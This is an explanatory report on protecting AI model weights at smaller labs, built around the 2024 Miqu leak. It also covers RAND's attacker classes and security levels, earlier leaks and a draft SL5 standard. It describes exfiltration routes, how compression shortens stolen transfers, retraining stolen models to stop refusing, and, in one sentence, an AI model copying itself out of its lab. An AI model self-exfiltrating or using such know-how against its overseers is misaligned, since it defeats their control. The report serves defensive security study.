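# Model weight security at smaller AI labs and the 2024 Miqu leak

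## What model weights are and how easily they can be copied

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Developers store them in computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model without the developer. Model weight security means keeping those files from people the developer hasn't chosen to share them with. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral AI, a French developer, posted a compressed copy of an unreleased Mistral model online, where it became known as Miqu. Later that year RAND (2024), an American research organization, published a study of how to secure weights against attackers ranging from amateurs to the best-resourced states. The study was mainly for developers of frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their day. Mistral was then a young company with a small staff, and it is much less clear how much protection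 a company like that can manage.

### What the file contains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program that runs the model turns the tokens of a prompt into lists of numbers, combines those numbers with the weights by multiplying and adding, repeats this through many layers, and ends with a score for every token that could come next. In training, the developer runs the program over a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight to raise the score of the token that came next in the text. The weights are a long list of numbers that stays fixed once training stops. Miqu has 69 billion weights, according to Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a catalogue page from a company that sells access to hosted models.

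Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the computing cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who copies the weights skips the data collection, the research and the training run. According to RAND, a thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and an outsider may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The architecture was no obstacle to running Miqu. Featherless describes the model as Llama-based, so it follows the layout of a model family that Meta had already published, and free software for running that layout was widely used.

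Computing power is a more serious constraint, and larger models need more of it. A computer generally has to load the whole file into memory. Miqu's largest file, at 48.8 GB, fits in the memory of a well-equipped laptop. Mistral's largest model as of late 2026, Mistral Large 4, does not. The French journalist Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral specifies four data-center processors for the compressed version. But a thief can rent such hardware, and the file does not degrade in storage.

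### Open-weight and closed models

Developers publish the weights of an open-weight model for anyone to download but withhold those of a closed model, so most customers can only use a closed model over the internet. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as current examples of closed models.

For 23 days, the public could use Mistral Large 4 but could not download its weights. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 through its API, an interface that lets a customer's software send prompts to machines the developer controls and receive the answers. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where people share model files, on 29 October.

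The difference matters because requests to an API go through the developer, who can log them, block some of them, bar a customer or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this when someone runs the file on their own machine. That person can also change the model by training it further on their own examples. A licence may still bind them legally. Mistral's licence for Large 4, for example, allows modification and commercial use but requires a separate agreement from anyone who wants to sell access to the model as a service. A person who obtained the file unlawfully, however, has little reason to respect a licence.

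Developers of closed models sometimes give copies of the weight files to a few customers or partners before a public release, or instead of one. Miqu leaked from one such customer.

### Why nobody can recall a published copy

Every downloaded copy of a model file works as well as the original. If a website removes the first posting, anyone who downloaded the model still has it and can post it again. The anonymous account miqudev first posted Miqu on Hugging Face as *miqu-1-70b*, and all three of its files were still listed there about a year later.

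By then other people had also altered the model and passed it on. A user named 152334H converted the largest file into a format that more software could read and published that version, which Featherless lists in its catalogue. Another user, wolfram, interleaved the layers of 152334H's version with copies of those layers to make a bigger model of 103 billion weights, published as *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*. That model's page links to compressed editions by two more users. To recall Miqu, Mistral would have had to find and delete all these versions and every private download.

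RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, "irreversibly leaked" models among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on Miqu and on an earlier leak of a Meta model. It also notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. Nearly all useful protection therefore has to come before the first copy becomes public.

### Quantization

Miqu's files were much smaller than the model Mistral had trained because whoever made them had used quantization, which means rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits (0s and 1s).

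Four weights of 0.137, −0.482, 0.291 and 0.700 occupy 64 bits when stored at 16 bits each, a common precision for finished models. Four bits can express only sixteen different values, so to store each weight in four bits, a program picks a step size for the group, here 0.1, and rounds each weight to a whole number of steps: 1, −5, 3 and 7. When the model runs, the program multiplies these numbers by the step size and gets 0.1, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. The last weight is unchanged, but the first is off by more than a quarter of its value. Many of these errors cancel over billions of weights, which is why a model can lose most of its bits and still work.

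The program also has to store the step sizes, so a "4-bit" file takes somewhat more than 4 bits per weight. In one current format, described in FriendliAI's *Mistral Nemo Instruct 2407 NVFP4 FP8*, every sixteen weights share one 8-bit step size, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. A few especially sensitive parts of the model stay at 16 bits. Other formats mix precisions more freely. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, a good mixture gives a much lower error for only slightly more bits.

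Quantization takes no special skill. llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers, includes a tool that does it with one command. According to the manual for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, a Llama model of 70 billion weights shrinks from 280.9 GB at 32 bits to 43.1 GB in a popular 4-bit format. People also have good reasons to quantize models they hold lawfully, such as speed. In the manual's measurements, a model of 8 billion weights produced about 72 tokens per second in the same 4-bit format, against 29 at 16 bits. A company that runs its own models may well have compressed copies for legitimate reasons, and each copy is as valuable to a thief as the original.

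The loss of quality depends on how coarsely the weights are rounded. The model card for an earlier Mistral AI model, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, reports that the 4-bit version performs similarly to the 8-bit one, with a small loss on image tests and a drop on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens. Outside companies have compressed Mistral Large 4 to between one and two bits per weight, but Lautier found no public measurement of how this affected its quality. For Miqu, the loss is hard to judge because outsiders have only the compressed files. When 152334H expanded the largest one back to 16 bits, the file grew, but the digits lost in rounding could not be restored (a weight rounded from 0.137 to 0.1 stays at 0.1). The expanded version still scored 75.49 on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, so the leaked model clearly worked.

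### Sizes and transfer times

The size of a weight file is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to give bytes. For Miqu's 69 billion weights at 16 bits:

69 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 138 billion bytes, or 138 GB.

Applying the same formula in reverse to the largest leaked file, which is 48.8 GB, gives a precision of about 5.7 bits per weight. An older manual for the compression tool, llama.cpp's *quantize*, lists a similar figure, 5.65, for a Llama model of similar size in the same format.

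Network speeds are measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so the transfer time is the size in bytes times eight, divided by the speed of the line. On an ordinary business connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, 48.8 GB takes 390 seconds. The table applies both formulas to Miqu and to Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion weights according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026). The times assume that no other traffic is using the line, and real transfers are somewhat slower.

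| File | Bits per weight | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu's model at 16 bits | 16 | 138 GB | 18 minutes |
| Miqu, largest leaked file | 5.7 | 48.8 GB | 6.5 minutes |
| Miqu, middle file | 4.8 | 41.4 GB | 5.5 minutes |
| Miqu, smallest file | 3.0 | 25.5 GB | 3.4 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits | 16 | 2.1 TB | 4.7 hours |
| Mistral Large 4 at exactly 4 bits | 4 | 525 GB | 70 minutes |
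| Mistral Large 4, actual 4-bit file | 4.6 | 610 GB | 81 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, smallest outside version | 1.8 | 233 GB | 31 minutes |

The gap between 525 and 610 GB comes from stored scales and uncompressed parts. The plain formula is close enough for rough planning, though it underestimates the size.

### Whether size gives a thief away

RAND's analysis assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and that this makes their theft "easier to monitor or prevent". The assumption is reasonable for Mistral Large 4 at full precision, since a network administrator could notice a transfer that fills a company's line for nearly five hours. It is weaker when the weights are compressed. A thief who can run a program on the machine that stores the weights can compress them before sending them, which cuts the traffic to a quarter or less, and a compressed copy may already be there.

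The assumption hardly applies to a model of Miqu's size. The whole model at 16 bits is less than 150 GB, and the largest leaked file would fit on a cheap memory stick. A transfer of six and a half minutes would also probably finish before a small company could read an alert and act on it, particularly at night. A 49 GB transfer might not look odd, either, at a company whose engineers download and upload open-weight models of that size for work.

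A model's size does help protect it if the lab limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. At a cap of 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of the speed in the table, copying out Miqu's largest file would take almost 11 hours, the 4-bit file of Mistral Large 4 between five and six days, and the 16-bit version more than 19 days. The cap delays theft least for the smallest models, which smaller labs are most likely to have. It also can't stop a leak by a customer who already holds the file with the developer's permission, because the leaked copy never crosses the developer's network.

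### Why protect weights, and what counts as a smaller lab

Developers have two reasons to protect model weights, and the older one is commercial. A competitor with the file gets the trained model without paying to train it, and customers who can run a leaked copy have less reason to pay for access. How much a developer could lose depends on its plans. One that intends to publish the model in three weeks loses three weeks of exclusivity and suffers some embarrassment, whereas a company that earns its money by selling access to a closed model could lose a large part of its income.

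The other reason is misuse, which mostly harms outsiders. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and watch their APIs for abuse. In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, news.at reports, and the company concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. Someone who has the weights can run the model without being monitored and can try to train it to stop refusing. RAND expects this concern to grow as models become more capable, until a theft could become a national security matter. The risk of misuse also gives governments an interest in how a private company stores its files. It is a weak reason to guard the weights of a model that the developer plans to publish, since publication gives everyone the same freedom, and a developer should not release the weights of a model that is too dangerous to leak.

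Smaller labs are companies that train their own large models with tens to hundreds of staff, far fewer than the largest developers employ. A lab that is small by this measure can still have a lot of money. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own data centers. A company can buy processors much faster than it can hire and train people to control who has access to them, so a lab may own a trillion-weight model while only a handful of its employees work on security.

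## What happened in the Miqu leak

Someone uploaded the Miqu files on about 28 January 2024, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on 31 January. Anyone could download and inspect the files, but almost everything outsiders know about how they leaked comes from one short post by Mensch.

### From the upload to the confirmation

VentureBeat reported that an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a set of files to Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b on or about 28 January. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the uploader, posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Users on X and LinkedIn soon began comparing test results and guessing at the model's origin.

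The uploader, miqudev, gave little information about the model's origin. The 491-byte description, *miqu 70b*, included no developer's name or licence. It listed the prompt format, the markers that separate a user's question from the model's answer, as "Mistral". miqudev also told users to leave certain settings alone because the model had "32k seen tokens", meaning it could handle about 32,000 tokens at once. miqudev may have known how the developer trained the model, but anyone with a copy could have looked up such settings, because files of this type store them alongside the weights.

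The prompt format suggested that the model came from Mistral but did not prove it, since anyone who trains a model further can adopt another company's format. The name was weaker evidence. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked on LinkedIn whether it stood for "MIstral QUantized". But "Miqu" also sounds like Miku, the name of several anime characters, and a later edit to miqudev's page added a video called miku.mp4.

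Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. The theory was somewhat plausible because the company had recently released Mixtral, then its strongest open-weight model, as a bare torrent (a file that people download in pieces from one another), according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Others blamed an employee or a customer.

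Mensch responded on X on 31 January, the day Slashdot carried VentureBeat's report of his post, and wrote that an employee of a customer had leaked the model. He also used the account arthurmensch to propose a change to the model's description on Hugging Face, titled *Might consider attribution*, but did not ask for the files to be removed. With that change, the description was 8.53 kB. A later listing has a slightly longer version, so whoever controlled the miqudev account had apparently accepted the edit and was still maintaining the page after the leak became public.

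### What Mensch claimed

Mensch blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". If he was right, the leak came from inside a customer's company rather than from Mistral's own staff or network. "Over-enthusiastic" is either a guess about motive or a euphemism, though the uploader did give the model away for free. Mensch did not say whether the employee ran the miqudev account or passed the files to someone who did.

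Mensch described the leaked copy as "quantised (and watermarked)". Outsiders can confirm from the files that the model is quantized, but they have to take his word for the watermark, a hidden mark that shows where a copy came from. He did not say whether every customer received the same mark. Mistral could have identified the source from the file alone only if each customer's mark was different. Within about three days, he did know what kind of person had leaked the model and from what kind of organization. A mark unique to that customer would explain this, but so would a confession, a call from the customer, or a very short customer list.

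Mensch wrote that the model was "old" and that Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2, which Meta had published in July 2023. Retraining means further adjusting Meta's finished weights on new text, which saves much of the work of starting from random numbers. Mistral began as soon as it had access to its whole cluster of processors, so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. Training ended on the day the company released Mistral 7B, its first public model, in late September 2023. The model was about four months old when it leaked, and Mistral had since released Mixtral.

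Mensch also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", though in his next sentence he described the recipients as "a few selected customers". He probably meant that Mistral had given customers the files themselves with few restrictions, rather than that it had published them. The phrase makes the loss sound smaller, which was clearly in Mensch's interest, but it also amounts to an admission that Mistral had put copies where it could no longer control them.

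Outsiders can check only the technical part of Mensch's statement. The files are quantized, the prompt format is Mistral's, and the weights load in standard software for Llama models. Nobody outside Mistral and the customer can confirm that the customer's employee leaked the files, an explanation less embarrassing for Mistral than a leak by its own staff. Still, nothing in the files or the public discussion contradicts Mensch's account, and it is the best one available.

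### Three files and no original

The page had three files, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, all in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format. In the file names, miqudev labeled the compression formats q2, q4 and q5, after the nominal number of bits per weight. There was no 16-bit version, and the only ones that have appeared since are those that other people made from the compressed files.

One explanation is that the employee never had the original. Mensch's wording supports this, since he wrote that the employee had leaked a quantized version, not that the employee had quantized the model. In the discussion under arthurmensch's edit, one user asserted without evidence that Mistral had shared a compressed version with some partners and that somebody might have made the smaller files from it. This is possible because llama.cpp can round weights that have already been rounded, with a further loss of quality.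 Several other users in the discussion asked for the 16-bit weights, but the uploader never supplied them.

The uploader may also have had the original and compressed it to make it easier to share. If Mistral handed out only a compressed copy, then its best version of the model never left the company, and it had taken an easy precaution that partly worked. The leaked copy was still usable, though. Another user in the discussion ran it on a $30-a-month rented server without a graphics processor and got answers to prompts of under 2,000 tokens in less than a minute.

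### Back to 16 bits

Other people had expanded the model to 16 bits before Mensch commented on it. Labonne's post, which VentureBeat quoted alongside the confirmation, already linked to 152334H's version, and 152334H credited an earlier attempt by a user called alpindale. The main difficulty was that llama.cpp arranges some weight tables differently from PyTorch, the software most researchers use for training, so a converter has to put the numbers back in the right order. 152334H claimed only to have done this "less wrongly" than alpindale.

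Converting the model to PyTorch's format made it much easier to alter, because people could use tools they already had to train it further on their own examples or combine it with other models. The conversion could not restore the lost precision.

The converted model did not reproduce the compressed model's behavior exactly either. According to the model card for the version that Featherless lists, 152334H gave the converted model and the 48.8 GB file the same prompt, a request for ornate prose. The first 22 words of the two answers were identical, but then one continued with "of such enchanting allure" and the other with "so enchantingly adorable", and the texts diverged. The two programs do their arithmetic slightly differently, and when two possible next words have nearly the same score, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. Every later word then depends on that choice. 152334H's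 description of the match as rough but not complete seems fair.

The expanded model was also harder to run. 152334H warned that it might need many graphics processors, and tested it by spreading each copy over four. People who only wanted to chat with Miqu had no reason to use the 16-bit version, which was for those who wanted to build something from it.

### How good the model was

The best-documented scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran for open-weight models, where the converted version averaged 76.59 over six tests in early 2024. 152334H also ran four of the tests privately, with somewhat different settings.

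| Test | What the model has to do | Leaderboard | 152334H's own run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 73.04 | not run |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation of a passage | 88.61 | 86.90 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 75.49 | 74.01 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common falsehoods | 69.38 | not run |
| Winogrande | Work out which noun a sentence refers to | 85.32 | 79.87 |
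| GSM8K | Solve word problems in arithmetic | 67.70 | 70.43 |

The two columns differ by more than five points on Winogrande even though the weights are the same, so a gap of a point or two between models on such tests means little. All these figures were also measured on the rounded weights rather than Mistral's original.

Much of the excitement in January 2024 came from comparisons with GPT-4, then the strongest model by most measures, but the evidence for them was thin. The Decoder reported that in users' early tests Miqu equaled or beat Mixtral in most cases and sometimes beat Mistral Medium, a more capable model that the company sold only through its API. It came second to GPT-4 in a single benchmark. VentureBeat reported that the test on which Miqu approached GPT-4 was EQ-Bench, in which a model judges the feelings of characters in a dialogue. A high EQ-Bench score is a poor guide to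 how well a model writes code or solves math problems. Someone who further trained the converted version reported an EQ-Bench score of 84.89 for the resulting model, but they measured it themselves and gave no other scores.

Even so, in the early tests, Mensch's "old model", which Mistral had finished four months earlier, was about as good as the best one the company had published, and users could now get it for free. That advantage didn't last long, and the model card for wolfram's enlarged Miqu refers readers to Mistral's "newer, better, official models".

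### Copies and descendants

The files spread in several ways. The simplest was copying the whole repository, as safesign did in *miqu 70b*, which reposted miqudev's files and description to another account under the name v0.2. A search for "Miqu" in model names would have missed this copy.

Merged models are harder to classify. wolfram's *miquliz-120b-GGUF* alternates blocks of layers from the converted Miqu with blocks from another 70-billion-weight model. According to the recipe on its page, 76 of its 137 layers come from Miqu. wolfram credited Mistral for the "original (unreleased) model" and miqudev for the leaked one, and warned in capitals that the merged model was based on a leaked asset, had no licence and was for use at the reader's own risk.

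152334H added a licence to the converted weights that let people use, change and sell them but prohibited merging them with other models. These terms probably had little force, since 152334H had no permission to distribute the weights. At least one user objected in the Hugging Face discussion, writing that Miqu was stolen and that an early-access model might have serious faults that Mistral had not yet found. Most of the replies were jokes, thanks, or requests for more.

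### What is still inference, and what never came out

Many people took Miqu for an early version of Mistral Medium, which is plausible. Users found that the two gave similar answers, with Miqu somewhat weaker on harder problems, and a company that lets selected customers try an early model is likely to develop it into a product. But Mensch's statement did not mention Medium, and two models from one developer can give similar answers because they were trained on the same data, even if neither is based on the other. Some forum users suggested instead that Mistral had built Miqu for one customer whose data was too sensitive to send over an API. Mensch referred to several selected customers, which makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

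How much the leak could have cost Mistral depends on how Miqu was related to Mistral Medium. If Miqu was an early version of Medium, the public received a rough substitute for a model Mistral was charging for. Mistral lost very little in sales if Miqu was only a stopgap that the company had already abandoned.

Mistral did not name the customer or release the contract, so outsiders don't know whether the terms restricted copying or how many of the customer's employees could access the files. Mistral also has not described the watermark, and there is no public record of a penalty for the employee or the customer. The missing contract is probably the most serious gap for anyone trying to learn from the case, because without it outsiders can't tell whether the customer broke clear rules or Mistral had set hardly any.

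### Earlier leaks

Miqu had a close precedent in the leak of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA for noncommercial research only, approving applicants case by case. CyberScoop reported that someone posted a download link on 4chan on 3 March, about a week after the release. Someone also proposed adding a link to the leaked files to Meta's code repository. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, LLaMA was the first proprietary AI model from a major technology company to leak to the public.

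Meta did not deny the leak. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) notes that the company acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended sharing its models with researchers and planned to continue. Meta also appeared to be trying to have copies removed. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, passed on a copyright complaint from Meta about one user's repository, which then went offline.

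In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of the release and what it had done to prevent abuse. A press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), described Meta's vetting as apparently "minimal". That was the senators' impression, not the result of an investigation, but the speed of the leak gives it some support.

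By contrast, nobody had entrusted NovelAI's files to the people who spread them. NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating images, developed by a small company called Anlatan. On 6 October 2022, three days after the image generator opened, a data breach exposed the service's software. In a copyright notice to GitHub dated 30 November, nearly eight weeks later, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user had copied code from a private repository without permission and had distributed its "model and development code" for the second time. The company asked GitHub to take down that user's repository and 23 copies by other people. Many of the copies had "lowvram" in their names, which indicates that people had adapted the stolen software for cheaper graphics cards with little memory.

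The least documented case is SDXL 0.9, an image model that Stability AI announced in June 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights with an academic email address, for noncommercial research only, while the company collected feedback. Under Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement*, a person accepted the terms by clicking a button or by using the software. Users reported soon afterwards that the weights were circulating outside the program. The company's documents show who could get the files but don't identify who passed them on. Stability AI had already planned an open release for mid-July, so a leak could shorten its control over the weights by only a few weeks.

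| Leak | Who held the copy | How it got out | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | The developer | An intruder took it | Sent takedown notices |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Approved researchers | Someone posted a torrent on 4chan | Sent takedown requests and defended its release policy |
| SDXL 0.9, summer 2023 | Researchers who had applied | Users reported copies online; the route is unconfirmed | Went ahead with the open release |
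| Miqu, January 2024 | An early-access customer | The customer's employee leaked it, according to Mensch | Confirmed the leak and suggested attribution |

In at least two of the four cases, and probably three, the copy came from people or organizations the developer had approved, outside its own systems. Meta's great wealth did not protect it, because its weak point was the list of people it had approved. A smaller lab has the same weak point and may find it harder to refuse access, since a young company needs its first customers more than Meta needed any particular researcher.

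Four cases are too few to show which route is most common, and they are not a representative sample. The public heard about these leaks because someone posted the files. A competitor or intelligence agency that stole weights would keep quiet, and the developer might never notice. Break-ins could therefore be far more frequent than they appear from this list.

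## Deciding which weights to protect, and against whom

Public leaks are a poor guide to the attackers a lab should prepare for. For its 2024 study, RAND instead interviewed 32 specialists (31 according to its conclusion). They were 14 staff of frontier AI companies, six government national security officials, security experts from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats (people who misuse access their organization gave them).

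Labs can use the study's scale to compare their protection with the attackers they fear. RAND calls its lists of measures benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not a standard, and the study doesn't recommend a level for any particular lab. Choosing one requires a separate judgment about how much a stolen model would matter.

### How RAND built its scale

RAND first grouped attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, based on their skill, money, staff and existing access. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

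It then lists 38 attack vectors, the methods someone could use to get at a weight file, in nine categories. For most of them, it cites evidence that somebody has already used the method successfully on a real system. It includes a few based only on the experts' word, either because most of those who commented thought the method new but likely, or because several knew of attacks that had never become public. Most of the examples come from outside AI.

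| Category | Vectors | One of RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Intruders reached LastPass through a flaw in an employee's home media software, two years after a fix came out |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Criminals rent out a phishing service that defeats two-step logins for $400 a month |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Attackers forged security certificates at DigiNotar and exposed Google accounts in Iran |
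| Bypassing the security system | 3 | A Heathrow Airport employee dropped a memory stick with security plans in the street |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Researchers extracted a small part of several OpenAI models through the ordinary API |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Researchers picked up decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Thieves posing as janitors put keystroke recorders on a London bank's computers |
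| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Hackers entered the retailer Target's network through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A Motorola engineer stole trade secrets |

The experts then rated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only common protections, and scored the most capable attacker in each class. The published scores only roughly show the middle of the experts' opinions, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most commented on only a minority of the vectors.

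The scores determine which security level most measures belong to. If a vector scores above 1 for OC2 attackers but not for OC1, the measures against it belong in security level 2 (SL2), even if a state could use it much more easily. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, so they also reflect a good deal of judgment. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. A lab that has no reason to fear states probably doesn't need to defend against those eight.

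### The five levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Keep sensitive data on company systems; require two-step logins; log access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks (OC2) | Keep weights only on servers; track copies across the company network; have outsiders test the defenses |
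| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; require two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Limit outgoing data in hardware; use confidential computing; keep four independent layers of defense |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Store weights on a completely isolated network; supervise everyone who has access; keep eight independent layers |

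Confidential computing means hardware that keeps data encrypted while it is processed, so that the machine's operator can't read it.

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, although RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A lab could therefore complete every SL2 measure and still have no grounds for claiming that it could stop a disgruntled employee.

RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. The measures needed against each overlap only partly, and SL3 includes them all. A lab that mainly worries about its own staff and its customers' staff could therefore start with SL3's measures against insiders. Grouping insiders with crime syndicates also makes some of them sound more skilled than they are. As far as anyone knows, the person who leaked Miqu needed only a copy of the files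 and an internet connection.

RAND clearly wrote some of the SL3 limits with large companies in mind. It would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection with limited output, and at most 20 people copy the weights. A lab with 80 employees could give all of them the first kind of access without exceeding the cap. RAND also requires each person to have a concrete need for access, and in a small company that rule matters more than the cap.

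RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It also did not think that anyone using off-the-shelf products and standard practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL4 and SL5 lists are therefore less authoritative than the lower three, which smaller labs are most likely to use.

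Experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some thought this would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be useless and severely disrupt that work. Opinions on model extraction, which means reconstructing weights from the answers to a very large number of queries, ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

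They did agree that insiders are a significant risk. Many also recommended confidential computing as the next big step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production use.

RAND gives several reasons to think its assessment is too optimistic. Many of the national security experts said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The analysis also mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret. A lab has a harder task if its own government is willing to use state power against it.

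### What the SL5 standard adds

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers and strategists, has since tried to work out what the top level would take in practice. It published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The group wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

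The paper describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion and can use a state's existing infrastructure.

To resist such an operation, a lab would do its development work on a network with no outside connections. The machines that handle the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves" within that network. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only code the lab had tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should stop a thief from removing the weights even if every other defense failed. Staff would enter the protected rooms through double interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest level of vetting would have to be present at all times.

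This design would make some ordinary work much harder. Any data transfer above the limit would have to be made on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they consider current AI processors inadequate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and the commercial products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks.

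The draft covers more than RAND's study does, including research, software and the data that goes into and comes out of a model. It also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider, though it has no specific measures against that yet.

It is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating AI research and whose models are worth more inside the company than as a product. Mistral was in almost the opposite position in 2023, when it trained Miqu so that it could start working with customers quickly. A smaller lab can borrow the idea of keeping the weights on a few machines with limited output, but most of the other measures would be excessive for any model it is likely to own.

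### Scoring the Miqu arrangement

RAND's introduction mentions the Miqu leak but does not score it against the benchmarks. If Mensch's account is right and Mistral gave customers the weight files, the known facts are enough for a partial score.

RAND considered on-premises deployment, in which another organization runs the model on its own machines. But its weight-security measures for SL1 to SL3 deal with the lab's own staff, devices and network, with no separate terms for a customer's site. On a strict reading, the customer in the Miqu case is an outsider, and giving it a readable file breaks the rules immediately. On a generous reading, the customer becomes part of the protected system, and its staff and servers have to meet the same requirements as the lab's.

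| Benchmark measure | What is known about Miqu | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SL1: sensitive data stay on the organization's systems | Mistral gave copies to customers, and a customer's employee leaked one | Not met on the strict reading |
| SL1: the organization logs access to the weights | Neither company has described any logs | Unknown |
| SL2: weights never become an ordinary file on an arbitrary computer | The leaked copies were ordinary files that free software could open | Not met |
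| SL2: the organization tracks copies across its network | A watermark helps only once a copy turns up | Probably not met |
| SL3: even authorized users cannot read the weights directly | Someone at the customer could copy the whole model | Not met |
| SL3: suppliers with access are as secure as the organization | Mensch wrote that Mistral distributed the model "quite openly" | Unknown, probably not met |
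| SL3: several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy | Mistral has not said who approved the customers' copies | Unknown |

The arrangement fails SL3 on either reading and almost certainly fails SL2. Whether it fails SL1 depends on the reading. If the customer counts as part of the system, the employee broke the rule about keeping data internal, and Mistral didn't. SL1 offers little protection against such a breach because it relies only on staff following the rule.

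The score covers the arrangement with customers, not Mistral's own network, which may have been well defended. RAND lists less secure copies as a separate attack vector and warns that thieves can get the weights from one even when the rest of the system is well protected. Miqu fits that description well.

Of RAND's other vectors, "vendors with access to information" fits the leak better than "organizationally approved access". The vendor vector covers breaches at another company that expose the lab's data even though the two networks are separate. A customer is not a vendor, but a lab that gives a customer a copy of its weights runs the same risk. RAND uses "organizationally approved access" for cases in which an organization's own leaders knowingly cooperate with the attacker, for instance because someone pays them to provide access in secret. Mistral's leaders approved the customer's access,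 but nothing suggests that they or the customer's managers approved the leak.

Meeting SL2 in full would not have been enough, since that level isn't designed to stop insiders. SL3 would have required Mistral to let the customer use the model but not read its weights, which is very hard when the customer controls the machine. Confidential computing is meant to solve this, but RAND places it at SL4 and considered it unready even in mid-2024, several months after the leak. In autumn 2023, about the only practical way to prevent this kind of leak was to keep the files and offer customers an API.

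### Whether Miqu needed protecting

The obvious objection to this scoring is that SL3 was the wrong standard for Miqu. RAND excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, and Miqu looks like one of them. Mensch called it old, and Mistral had already published a model of about the same quality. Anyone who wanted to misuse a language model in January 2024 gained very little from the leak.

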